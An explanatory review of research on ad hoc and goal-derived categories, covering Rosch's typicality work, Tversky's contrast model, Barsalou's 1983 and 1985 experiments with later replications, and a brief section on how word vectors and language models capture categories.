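# Ad Hoc Categories: How People Group Things to Serve a Goal, and How to Test Whether Machines Can

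## Categories and typicality before 1983

An ad hoc category is a group of things that people put together to serve a goal. For example, children, pets and family heirlooms are all things to save from a house fire, though hardly anyone would ordinarily call them a category. Such categories cut across familiar kinds and are not yet established in memory. Researchers now use them to test language and vision models, because a model can learn from its training data that robins go with pigeons, but it has to infer from the goal that a dog goes with a photograph album.

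The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave ad hoc categories their name. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) contrasted them with what he called common categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, which later work calls taxonomic categories. He defined an ad hoc category as one that violates the correlational structure of the environment and that most people do not usually think of. The phrase "correlational structure" comes from work that Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues at Berkeley published in the 1970s.

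### Why some groupings look natural

Many psychologists and anthropologists of the time held that a child first perceives the world as a continuum and learns from its culture how to divide it into categories. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, replied that this would be reasonable only if every attribute occurred with every other equally often. In the actual world, creatures with feathers tend to have wings, and things that look like chairs are better for sitting on than things that look like cats. This tendency of properties to occur together is called correlational structure. The category of birds corresponds to one cluster of such properties, so a person who learns only that an animal has feathers can guess many of its other properties.

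Rosch and colleagues described the clumps by cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. Feathers almost always indicate a bird, while flying is a weaker cue because bats and aeroplanes also fly. They argued that the sum of the cue validities of a category's attributes is highest at a middle level of generality, which they called basic, such as chair rather than furniture or kitchen chair. To test this, they had 200 students list attributes for 90 object names from nine taxonomies, with 75 seconds for each name. In *Principles of Categorization*, a later summary of the research, Rosch reported that the students listed very few attributes for words like furniture and significantly more for words like chair, but not significantly more for words like kitchen chair than for words like chair. Plants and animals were an exception, with the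 basic level at tree instead of oak, which Rosch attributed to how little the students knew about trees.

In the 1976 study, Rosch and colleagues excluded any broad category that cut across many other taxonomies, giving food as an example. This was sensible, since they wanted neat hierarchies, but it left cross-cutting categories out of their evidence. Barsalou's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) treats food as a goal-derived category, his term for any grouping that cuts across kinds to serve a goal, whether new or well established. Food includes apples, salmon and baked goods because people eat them, and people use the grouping so often that it has its own word.

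Rosch opened *Principles of Categorization* with an imaginary encyclopedia from Jorge Luis Borges, which divides animals into classes such as those that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, and those that have just broken a flower vase. Rosch remarked that no culture classifies things that way. The claim was about classes that a culture keeps and names, so it does not rule out groupings that one person makes for a single occasion, like Barsalou's example of things to sell at a garage sale.

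Rosch also came to doubt that attributes exist in the world independently of the people who perceive them. Students had listed "large" for piano, which is true compared with other furniture but false compared with buildings. They had listed "you eat on it" for table, which requires some knowledge of what people do. If human purposes help decide what counts as an attribute, then the line between categories that follow the structure of the world and categories that follow a goal is less sharp than it appeared in the 1976 paper.

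### Better and worse members

A chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase. Psychologists call this difference typicality, and they usually measure it by asking people to rate, often on a seven-point scale, how good an example of the category each item is. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) note in their review, *Typicality*, that people who list the members of a category also produce the typical ones sooner and more often. Barsalou's wider term, graded structure, covers the whole ordering from the best members, through unclear cases, to clear non-members. Even non-members differ, since people take longer to deny that a bat is a bird than to deny that a chair is one.

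The standard evidence on unclear cases comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). In *Natural categories*, they asked thirty college students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and the same student often gave different answers in the two sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. Hampton later reanalysed their data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with typicality along a fairly regular curve. Some of the exceptions were items that people did not know well, or that they associated with the category for reasons other than membership.

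Typicality is of interest because it affects more than ratings, and Rosch's summary of the research reports its effects nearly everywhere psychologists looked. People confirm the membership of typical items faster, and children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do. People also mark the difference in ordinary speech. They can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say that of a robin.

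### Family resemblance

Typicality depends on more than how often people encounter a thing. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, gives the example that most people see rugs and tables every day, but a table is a much more typical piece of furniture. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares properties with other members of its category and lacks the properties of rival categories. They took the term "family resemblance" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word covers need not all share any one element. Each may share elements with only some of the others, as in the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter is an element.

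To measure family resemblance, Rosch and Mervis took twenty items from each of the six most common categories of concrete nouns in English (furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable and clothing). Twenty students, out of 400 in all, listed the attributes of each item, with a minute and a half per item. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of an item's attributes to get its family resemblance. If twelve of the twenty pieces of furniture have legs, for example, a chair gets twelve points for its legs. They ranked the items in each category by this total and again by typicality ratings from an earlier study. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

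In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two none did. The attribute shared by every fruit, "you eat it", is also true of many other things. Typical members had much more in common with one another. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis thought this explained why participants kept insisting that all members of a category must have many features in common, since they think of cars and trucks when they hear the word "vehicle".

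Those figures are correlations within categories that the students had known since childhood, so they are not enough to conclude that shared properties make an item typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much each string shared with the others. Strings with more family resemblance were easier to learn and quicker to identify, and people rated them more typical. Together, these results are strong evidence for family resemblance in taxonomic categories. They may not extend to categories that people put together for an occasion, since none of the six everyday categories was of that kind. Barsalou later found that typicality in goal-derived categories follows closeness to an ideal, such as zero calories in a diet food.

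### A formula for similarity

Family resemblance is a claim about similarity, and Barsalou's model of how people compare an item with a category took its account of similarity from Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Most earlier theories had represented objects as points in a space and their dissimilarity as the distance between the points. Tversky objected that distance is the same in both directions, while judged similarity is not. For example, people judged North Korea more similar to Red China than Red China to North Korea. Also, two points that are both near a third cannot be far apart, but similarity does not follow this rule. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all.

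Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, compares lists of properties:

sim(A,B) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the sets of properties of the two things. A∩B contains the properties they share, A−B those only A has, and B−A those only B has. The function f weights any set of properties by how salient they are. The nonnegative numbers θ, α and β set how much the shared properties add to similarity and how much each set of unshared properties subtracts from it. When α and β differ, A can be more similar to B than B is to A.

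Suppose the concept "bird" consists of six properties: feathers, wings, a beak, laying eggs, flying and nesting in trees. Let f count properties, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. A robin has all six and also a red breast, which the concept lacks, so its similarity to "bird" is 6 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 5.5. A penguin shares feathers, wings, a beak and laying eggs. It adds swimming and living in cold places, and it lacks flying and nesting in trees, so its similarity is 4 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. By this measure, the robin is the more typical bird. Tversky measured how prototypical a thing is by comparing it in the same way with every member of its category, and showed that Rosch and Mervis's score is a special case in which shared properties get nearly all the weight.

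The similarity the model predicts depends heavily on which properties are chosen and how they are weighted. Tversky conceded that any experimental test of the model also tests the experimenter's reading of the features. The weights also change with the other items being compared. People rated neighbouring countries as more alike when the list mixed European pairs with American ones than when every pair came from one continent, because "European" distinguishes countries only in a mixed list. This flexibility lets the formula cover things to save from a burning house. A child, a dog and a necklace have almost no similarity when ordinary properties are weighted equally, but they are nearly alike when almost all the weight is on "irreplaceable". A theory of ad hoc categories would have to explain where that weight comes from, which the formula alone cannot do.

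### Agreement between people and between averages

Nearly all these findings rest on averages over many raters, and averages can make people look more unanimous than they are. Rater agreement is how well one person's typicality judgements predict another's. The stability of the average is how well the mean ratings of one group predict those of another. Suppose that two groups of two people each rate four fruits from 1 to 7:

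| | Apple | Pear | Fig | Olive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average, group one** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average, group two** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two groups' average judgements are identical, so they correlate at 1. Yet within each group the two raters' judgements correlate at 0, and the mean correlation over all six pairs of raters is about 0.3. Differences between raters cancel perfectly in this contrived table, but only approximately in real groups, where they cancel more completely as the group gets larger.

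Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reported both figures for the same 31 students, who rated items in ten categories. The average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the category. The correlation between one student's ratings and another's ranged from 0.22 for monsters to 0.70 for clothing. Most of the gap arises because averaging over raters raises the correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory, the averages of two groups of n raters should correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two single raters. For monsters, where r = 0.22, two groups of 15 should correlate at 0.81, and the two halves of Scott's group correlated at 0.78.

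A high correlation between halves is thus weak evidence that individuals share a concept. Scott relied more on a different comparison: for six categories, the students' averages correlated at 0.81 to 0.97 with those Rosch had collected about thirty years earlier and three thousand miles away. Those correlations are impressive for averages, but they are weak evidence about any one person. Anyone who scores a machine against human averages also needs the individual figures, because a model that correlates with the average at 0.6 could be doing better or worse than an ordinary person.

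### Word vectors and language models

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program computes for a word from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words that people use alike get similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point in space, robin lies close to pigeon and both lie some way from sofa. This treats similarity as distance, the view Tversky criticised, and gives each word one fixed position. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, also turns words into lists of numbers, but it adjusts them to the surrounding passage, so "dog" in a story about a fire need not have the same list as "dog" in a story about a vet. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, followed familiar categories more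 clearly than word vectors did. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models recover the broad categories people use but capture typicality poorly. On the models' starting vectors, which do not yet reflect context, the correlation with human judgements was 0.38 for BERT, an older Google model, and below 0.15 for most next-word models. Words are close in such a space largely because they appear near the same words in text. Robin and pigeon do so in all kinds of passages, but child, dog and necklace do so mainly in passages about fires and other emergencies, so groupings that cut across kinds are harder to capture.

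## Barsalou's 1983 experiments on ad hoc categories

Rosch and her colleagues learned about typicality almost entirely from categories that people had known since childhood. Barsalou wanted a theory that also covered the sets people put together for an occasion, such as places to look for antique desks. His paper defines such sets, proposes a model of how people judge and remember them, and reports four experiments with undergraduates.

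### The definition

Barsalou defined an ad hoc category as one that violates correlational structure and that most people do not usually think of. Things to take from one's home during a fire violate correlational structure because each has more in common with things outside the category than with the other members. A dog, for example, is much more like other mammals than like a stereo, but the category includes the stereo and excludes most mammals because they are not in the house.

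A set can meet one condition without the other. Food cuts across kinds, but people think of it every day. Familiarity also varies from person to person, so things to take on a camping trip may be an ad hoc category for a beginner but not for someone who camps every month.

Neither condition in Barsalou's definition involves a goal. He used goals to explain why anyone would see such a mixed collection as a category, but things that can float meet his definition even when nobody needs something to float. For his experiments, he chose categories that seemed to him unusual and rarely thought of, and left measuring their correlational structure for future work.

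### The comparison-network model

Barsalou explained typicality and familiarity by two separate mechanisms, and most of his predictions come from keeping them apart.

A single similarity comparison produces a category's whole graded structure. A person compares the concept of an item with the concept of the category, roughly as Tversky's contrast model describes, and the more similar the two are, the more typical the item. Unclear cases are items whose similarity is close to the minimum needed for membership. Among non-members, the less similar an item is to the category concept, the better an example it is of what lies outside the category.

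Familiarity comes from a network of associations between concepts and properties. An association gets stronger the more often, and the more recently, a person has had it in mind. Thinking of one concept sends activation along its associations, more activation builds up at the end of strong ones, and a concept comes to mind when enough activation reaches it. Years of use have strengthened three kinds of association in a taxonomic category:

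- from the category to its members, so that "furniture" brings "chair" to mind;
- from the members to the category, so that "oak", "maple" and "pine" bring "tree" to mind;
- among the category's own properties, such as wings, feathers and flying, which makes the concept itself easy to find in memory.

An ad hoc category should have few or none of these, because people have rarely thought of it.

Typicality depends on similarity and not on the strength of associations, so people should agree about the typical members of ad hoc categories as much as they agree about typical birds. But tasks that rely on associations should be harder, so people should list the members less consistently and more slowly, remember them less well, and have trouble naming the category when they see only its members. Barsalou contrasted these predictions with the possibility that people treat an ad hoc category as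 a plain list, in which every member is as good as any other.

The prediction about typicality also depends on an assumption outside the model, that different people who read the same label form much the same category concept. If one person thinks of a house fire in terms of rescuing living things and another in terms of limiting financial loss, they will rank a dog and a stereo differently, however well the comparison works. Barsalou conceded that predicting which properties a goal will bring to mind was perhaps one of the hardest problems about ad hoc categories. His experiments on agreement therefore test this assumption along with the model.

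### Experiment 1: better and worse members

Barsalou gave twelve students eight sets of six items. Each set came with a short story and the name of a category. In one story, a man has double-crossed the Mafia and must leave Las Vegas. For the category "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", the students read options such as moving to the mountains of South America under a new identity, moving to Reno, and staying put. They circled the items that belonged to the category and then ranked all six from the best example to the worst.

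The average agreement between one student's ranking and another's was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Much of that comes from agreement about membership alone. If two students agree on which three items in a set are members and which three are not, but order the items within each group at random, their rankings will still correlate at 0.77 on average. The non-members were also often absurd. For example, one of the options for making friends was to get convicted of murder. Agreement within each group is better evidence for graded structure, and it was 0.54 among clear members and 0.37 among clear non-members. Combining these two figures with perfect agreement about membership gives an overall agreement of about 0.88, close to what Barsalou reported. If the students had treated the categories as plain lists, both within-group figures would have been near zero. The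 agreement within groups was moderate, though, and it comes from ordering only two or three items at a time.

In four of the eight sets, Barsalou included two items that he expected to divide people, such as moving to Reno, which is in the same state as Las Vegas. He scored agreement on each item by taking the difference between the number of students who circled it and the number who did not, then dividing by twelve. A unanimous verdict scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The sets with doubtful items averaged 0.79, and the sets without them averaged 0.97. Five of the eight doubtful items accounted for nearly all of this difference. Those five averaged 0.17, while everything else in the same four sets averaged 0.96.

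Barsalou calculated that guessing would produce a score of 0.04. This is too low, because the score ignores the sign, so chance majorities for and against an item don't cancel out. If twelve students answered by tossing coins, the average score would be about 0.23. The five doubtful items therefore divided the students as much as any item can be expected to.

Such a split can arise because each student is unsure about the item, or because each is quite sure but has a slightly different category in mind. McCloskey and Glucksberg had separated these possibilities by asking the same students twice, but Barsalou asked only once. He argued that the students were probably unsure, since typicality fell gradually among the clear members and confidence would presumably fall with it. This argument is plausible but indirect. The students agreed on the ranking at least as closely in the sets with unclear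 cases as in the others, which suggests that they ordered the items the same way but differed about where the category ended.

### Experiment 2a: listing members

In the next experiment, twenty students wrote down the first four members that came to mind for each of nine taxonomic and nine ad hoc categories, giving 80 answers per category. These included an average of 20.33 different members for the taxonomic categories and 37.00 for the ad hoc ones. Barsalou also gave twelve other students 15 seconds per category to write as many members as they could. They wrote an average of 5.67 for the taxonomic categories and 4.22 for the ad hoc ones, and every taxonomic category had a higher average than every ad hoc category.

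These results fit the prediction that associations from an ad hoc category to its members are weak. They would also occur if ad hoc categories simply had more members, since many things can fall on your head and each is less likely to come up. Barsalou's main reply concerned the most popular answers. Taxonomic categories had an average of 1.21 members that 16 or more of the twenty students named, but only 0.77 that 11 to 15 students named. No ad hoc category had a member that 16 or more students named. He argued that if only category size mattered, the number of members should fall steadily as popularity rises, so the increase at the top must come from very familiar members such as apple. The argument is reasonable, but across nine categories the increase amounts to about eleven items against seven. Barsalou accepted that category size might also matter.

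Later researchers have repeated the listing task on a larger scale. In *Memory Illusions and the Malleability of Categorical Knowledge*, Sôro (2019) collected lists from 425 psychology students in Lisbon for ten taxonomic and 63 ad hoc categories, eight of them from Barsalou's paper. He separated ad hoc categories that cut across kinds, such as things used to get a cat down from a tree, from those that pick out part of a single kind, such as fruits to throw at people. The table below shows the proportion of students who gave the most common answer, the next most common, and so on. The Lisbon figures cover only the ad hoc categories that cut across kinds.

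| Rank of answer | Taxonomic, 1983 | Ad hoc, 1983 | Taxonomic, Lisbon | Ad hoc, Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The Lisbon students could write as many members as they liked, so the two studies are not exactly comparable. In both, agreement was higher for taxonomic categories at every rank, but the gap for the most common answer was 0.28 in 1983 and only 0.09 in Lisbon, where the differences between types of category were significant only at the fourth and fifth ranks. The share of students who gave the top answer also varied much more among ad hoc categories, from 34% to 100%, than among taxonomic ones, from 65% to 92%. One of Barsalou's own categories, things that have a smell, drew 8.19 answers per student, more than any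 taxonomic category except clothes.

Anthony (2004), in *The Role of Situational Information in Conceptual Knowledge*, found a similar overlap. She gave fifty English students 90 seconds per category, and they listed an average of 14.80 fruits, 11.14 vehicles, 11.14 things people keep in their pockets, and 5.00 animals found on the Galápagos. When she put all ten categories in order, the numbers declined smoothly, with no break between taxonomic and ad hoc categories.

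In a second study, with 92 students, Anthony found that the wording of category names affected how many members students listed. For one group she replaced "things people keep in their pockets" with "things that may conveniently be kept in pockets" and reworded the other ad hoc names similarly. Another group saw the categories in the same order with the original names. For concrete, familiar ad hoc categories, students listed an average of 9.40 members with the new names and 11.00 with the original ones. The average for taxonomic categories, whose names had not changed, was 11.44 in one group and 11.9 in the other. A third group, which saw the taxonomic categories first and the original names, listed more members of the familiar ad hoc categories than of the taxonomic ones (11.79 against 10.70).

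The direction of Barsalou's result has therefore generally held up, but the clean separation between his two sets of categories has not. This weakens the contrast between two types of category more than it weakens the network model, in which associations can have any strength. Fruit can then be at one end of a scale and Galápagos animals at the other, with vehicles and the contents of pockets close together in between.

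### Experiment 2b: judging typicality

The companion experiment tested the prediction that typicality does not depend on familiarity. Barsalou chose six members from each of the eighteen categories, ranging from the one that students had listed most often to one that only one student had listed. Twelve new students rated them for typicality from 1 to 7, and another twelve ranked them.

Students' agreement on ratings was 0.50 for taxonomic categories and 0.56 for ad hoc ones, and their agreement on rankings was 0.57 and 0.54. Neither difference was significant. The average ratings of the six members varied at least as much in the ad hoc categories, with a standard deviation of 1.65 against 1.44. Students who had probably never thought about plunder taken by conquerors thus agreed about as well on its typical members as on those of furniture.

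The agreement of 0.50 for birds and fruit is a correlation between single raters. Sôro points out that the figures of about 0.9 in earlier studies came from correlating group averages. The two are compatible, since by the Spearman–Brown formula a correlation of 0.50 between single raters corresponds to 0.92 between the averages of two groups of twelve.

Combined with the listing data, this is the most important result in the paper, because the two kinds of category differed in how easily people listed their members but not in how people judged them. The result is weaker than it looks, because a comparison of nine categories with nine others could have missed a moderate difference. The choice of items also helped make the gradients similar. Of the 37 different members that students listed for an average ad hoc category, 34 came from five students or fewer, so a random sample would have consisted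 mostly of rare answers. Barsalou instead took six members spread evenly from common to rare, which ensured that every category had some obvious examples and some odd ones. The experiment therefore shows that ad hoc categories can have gradients as steep as those of taxonomic categories, but not how steep they usually are.

### Experiment 3: remembering members

In the third experiment, Barsalou had 36 students learn 48 words in twelve clusters of four. One group of twelve learned members of taxonomic categories and another learned members of ad hoc categories, with the name of the category before each cluster. The third group learned random clusters, such as grease, spider, admiral and copper, with a row of Xs in place of a name. The words in the three lists were about equally common and equally easy to picture. After three minutes on another task, the students had five minutes to write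 down as many of the words as they could, in any order.

| Free recall, average per student | Random | Ad hoc | Taxonomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of the 48 words | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Clusters with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.42 |
| Words recalled per such cluster (of 4) | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| Words that were not on the list | 1.08 | 0.92 | 2.42 |

The middle rows separate two steps of remembering, first getting back to a cluster and then recovering the words in it. The ad hoc group was better than the random group at recovering words within a cluster, so the category helped to organise them, but the ad hoc group was no better at getting back to clusters. Barsalou concluded that the concepts of ad hoc categories were no more accessible in memory than groups of unrelated words.

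The ad hoc and random groups both averaged 7.33 clusters, but this is weak evidence that the two conditions are equal. With twelve students per group, even the taxonomic group's advantage over the random group (9.42 against 7.33) only approached significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage for ad hoc categories. A second attempt was more informative. Barsalou gave the taxonomic and ad hoc groups the category names and asked them to try again. The ad hoc group now reached 10.75 of the twelve clusters and recalled 59% of the words, while the taxonomic group reached 11.75 and recalled 73%. The ad hoc group had evidently remembered many more words than it could recall without the category names.

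Guessing accounts for some of the taxonomic advantage. A student who remembers only that the list included vegetables can write down potato and corn, and some of those guesses would be right because the lists consisted of typical members. But guessing is unlikely to be the main reason, since during free recall the taxonomic group wrote only 1.50 more wrong words per student than the ad hoc group, compared with 7.68 more correct ones. The model also predicts these errors, because strong associations bring members to mind whether or not they were on the list.

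No group learned the ad hoc words without the category names, so the design also leaves unclear how much of the benefit over random clusters came from the names and how much from the words themselves. In *Examining the semantic relatedness effect on working memory with ad hoc categories*, Ishiguro, Guitard and Saint-Aubin (2025) compared memory with and without a category name in four experiments. They presented seemingly unrelated words, such as bone, fly and car, either alone or with the label "things that dogs chase". The label improved long-term memory substantially. In working memory, which briefly holds a few items while people use them, it had only a small effect on memory for the words themselves, and none in one experiment. This supports Barsalou's conclusion that an ad hoc category can organise what people learn, and it suggests that the label helps most when they have to retrieve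 the words later.

### Experiment 4: finding the category

In the last experiment, Barsalou reversed the task by giving 24 students fourteen sets of four items and asking them to find a category to which all four items in each set belonged. Coffee, perfume, leather and skunk, for example, are all things that have a smell. Eight sets came from ad hoc categories, three from taxonomic categories and three from no category. Half the students read a short story before each set, and the other half saw only the items. For each set, the students also rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to find a label.

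| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, ad hoc | 4.29 | 6.33 |
| Ease, taxonomic | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Agreement on the label, ad hoc | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on the label, taxonomic | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Barsalou measured agreement by having six judges group the labels that meant the same thing. He took the number of labels, added one, subtracted the number of distinct concepts, and divided by the number of labels, so twelve labels for a single concept score 1. For a set of twelve labels, the score of 0.59 without a story corresponds to nearly six different concepts, and the score of 0.90 with a story corresponds to slightly more than two. The students mostly saw the same category in the four things only when they had a story.

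Stories did not make taxonomic categories easier to find. The model predicts this, because the items bring these categories to mind by themselves. If anything, stories made the labels less uniform, though the drop from 0.98 to 0.89 was only marginally significant. Students who had read a story tended to write labels like "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit". Barsalou suggested that people may often tailor familiar categories to the situation in this way.

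Students could have inferred a label from the story alone, even though Barsalou kept the labels out of the stories. In one story, a man called Martin has moved to California, cannot think of anyone there who is a good friend, and decides to do something about it. A student could write "ways to make friends" without looking at the items. The random sets provide a partial check, because they came with stories too. Students gave a label to 14% of the random sets when there was a story and to 31% when there was none, so they were not simply turning each story into a category regardless of the items. Even so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the story by itself from its effect on how students saw the items.

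Barsalou concluded that ad hoc categories should come to mind only when a current goal calls for them, since it would be distracting to think of emergency firewood every time one saw a chair. This is convincing for a single object, but several members together can suggest a category without any stated goal. The students in his experiments found a label for 83% of the ad hoc sets even without a story.

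Memory errors provide further evidence. People who study a list of related words often falsely remember seeing another related word. Sôro, Ferreira, Semin and colleagues (2017), in *Ad hoc categories and false memories*, found such errors with lists of members of ad hoc categories, and Sôro's thesis reports that they occurred even when participants were not told the category's name. The errors were less frequent than those that taxonomic lists usually produce. In the first experiment, participants who were better at working out the category made more of them, but this correlation was not significant in a second experiment, which used categories chosen to exclude existing associations between the words. Overall, context makes ad hoc categories much easier to find, but it is not always necessary.

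### How the choice of categories limits the results

Each experiment had between 12 and 36 students, and Barsalou picked the ad hoc categories himself. Because there are indefinitely many such categories and nobody knows what kinds there are, he claimed only that some of them behave in the ways he described. That is enough to refute the theory that graded structure occurs only where categories follow the correlational structure of the world, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage in memory usually is. The overlap that Anthony and Sôro found suggests that its size depends heavily on which categories one picks. In the recall experiment, Barsalou checked that his main results held across categories as well as across students, which guards against one or two odd categories producing the effect, although no statistical test can make up for a selection that was not random.

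The selection of categories was also uneven. Of the nine ad hoc categories in Experiments 2a and 2b, only three clearly related to a person's goals: ways to make friends, ways to escape being killed by the Mafia, and plunder taken by conquerors. The other six were defined by a property, such as being able to float or being poisonous. In Experiment 3 nearly all twelve were of this kind, including things that can be eaten, things manufactured by humans, and liquids. People often think of things that can be eaten, since that is more or less the category of food.

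Any familiar categories in the ad hoc list would not seriously weaken the memory results. They would have made the list easier to remember, so the true difference between unfamiliar ad hoc categories and taxonomic ones may be larger than the one Barsalou measured.

It matters more for typicality. A category like things that can float has a strict criterion for membership, but Barsalou found that its members still vary in typicality. He suggested that things can meet a criterion to different degrees, in different ways or with different frequency. Coffee smells more strongly than milk, perfume smells different from a skunk, and a sailboat floats more often than a basketball. Properties unrelated to the criterion could also matter, just as someone who fits the stereotype of a doctor may seem a better example of one. None of these explanations requires a goal. The equal agreement in Experiment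 2b is therefore good evidence that categories can have a graded structure when they cut across familiar kinds, but weaker evidence about categories people form to achieve a goal. For those, Barsalou relied on two studies from his 1981 dissertation, in which typicality was related to goal-relevant properties but not to family resemblance.

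## What makes a member a good example of a goal-derived category

Barsalou's 1983 experiments showed that ad hoc categories have typical members, just as taxonomic ones do. But the members of an ad hoc category have little in common, so resemblance to the rest cannot explain why some are better examples than others. Barsalou's model compared each item with the concept of the category, but he had not specified what that concept contained. He tested three possibilities in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985).

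### Ideals, family resemblance and frequency

An ideal is a property that a member should have to best serve the category's goal. For clothes to wear in the snow, the ideal is warmth, so a down jacket is an excellent example even though it doesn't look much like a pair of boots. An ideal lies at an extreme that few members may reach. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, although hardly any food has none.

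Barsalou's second candidate was family resemblance, which he called central tendency. The third was frequency of instantiation, or how often people think they come across an item as a member of the category. This differs from general familiarity, since people are familiar with bricks but very few have seen one given as a birthday present.

Barsalou measured all three for taxonomic and goal-derived categories. Participants rated every member on ideals that researchers had chosen by intuition, and they also estimated frequency of instantiation. These measures tend to be correlated. For example, the warmest clothes are also the ones people often see in the snow. Barsalou therefore used partial correlations, which show how closely one measure follows typicality after removing the influence of the others. The table shows his results.

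| Does it predict typicality? | Taxonomic categories | Goal-derived categories |
|---|---|---|
| Family resemblance | Yes, most strongly | No |
| Closeness to an ideal | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| Frequency of instantiation | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| General familiarity | No | No |

A member of a goal-derived category can therefore be typical without resembling the other members. The family resemblance result is convincing because the same method found a strong effect in taxonomic categories. If anything, the estimates for ideals are probably too low, because a researcher who guesses the wrong ideal, or only one of several, will find a weaker correlation than the right ideal would have given.

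The effect of frequency is hard to explain with the 1983 model, in which frequently thinking of a member strengthens associations but doesn't change typicality. The model could still be right if frequency follows from goodness, as when people wear down-filled jackets in the snow because they are warm. The partial correlations controlled for goodness only as far as the chosen ideals measured it, so if the ideals were imperfect, some of the influence of goodness would have remained. Barsalou thought that frequency was a real cause and discussed other work that supported this view.

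Barsalou's second experiment tested for causation, as Rosch and Mervis had with their letter strings, and showed that both family resemblance and ideals affect typicality. It also showed that what makes a member typical of a category can change with context, so people may judge the same category's members by an ideal on one occasion and by family resemblance on another.

### Four things to have on a diet

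The table shows how an ideal reorders a category, using four items as an example. It gives each item a score by Rosch and Mervis's method, based on four properties other than calories. A carrot, for example, gets three points for being crunchy because three of the four items are crunchy. Calories are approximate, per 100 grams.

| | From a plant | Crunchy | Sweet | Vegetable | Resemblance | Calories |
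|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 40 |
| Apple | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 50 |
| Celery | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Diet cola | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The order by resemblance is carrot, apple, celery, diet cola. If the first four properties have a weight of zero, only calories count, and ranking the items by how close they come to zero calories gives diet cola, celery, carrot, apple. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, so the items that best resemble the others are mostly the worst for the goal.

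Tversky's contrast formula allows this kind of change in weights, but the weights alone don't explain the order a dieter would give. The average item in the table has about 26 calories. If people put all the weight on calories but compared each item with that average, celery would be the best example and diet cola the worst. To get the dieter's order, they must also compare the items with an extreme value instead of the average.

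### Formal models of ideals

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned this difference into a test between three mathematical models. They began with people's judgements of which members of a category are alike, and a standard procedure converted these into a space in which similar members lie close together. Each model then predicts typicality from a member's position:

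- In the prototype model, typicality falls with distance from the category's average position. If d is the distance, typicality is exp(−d).
- In the exemplar model, people compare the item with every member they remember. Typicality is the sum of exp(−d) over all the members.
- In the ideal model, one direction through the space is the ideal, and typicality is how far the item lies in that direction. If x is the item's list of coordinates and v points towards the ideal, typicality is x·v/|v|.

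The prototype and exemplar models favour members in the middle of the space or in its crowded parts. In the ideal model, typicality keeps rising the further an item lies in the right direction, so there is no best point.

Voorspoels and colleagues applied the models to eleven taxonomic categories, such as fish, tools and clothes, and ten ad hoc ones, including things to rescue from a burning house and wedding gifts. About thirty people rated the members of each category from 1 to 20. Because a flexible model can fit almost any data at its best settings, the researchers compared the models by their average fit over all possible settings. They repeated the analysis with different numbers of dimensions and set aside three categories for which the best model changed with that number.

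The exemplar model performed best in eight of the nine remaining taxonomic categories. The ideal model performed best in the ninth, which the paper identifies as birds in one place and fish in another. It also performed best in seven of the nine remaining ad hoc categories. The exceptions were weapons used for hunting, which may be too well established to count as ad hoc, and things used to bake an apple pie, for which no model did well.

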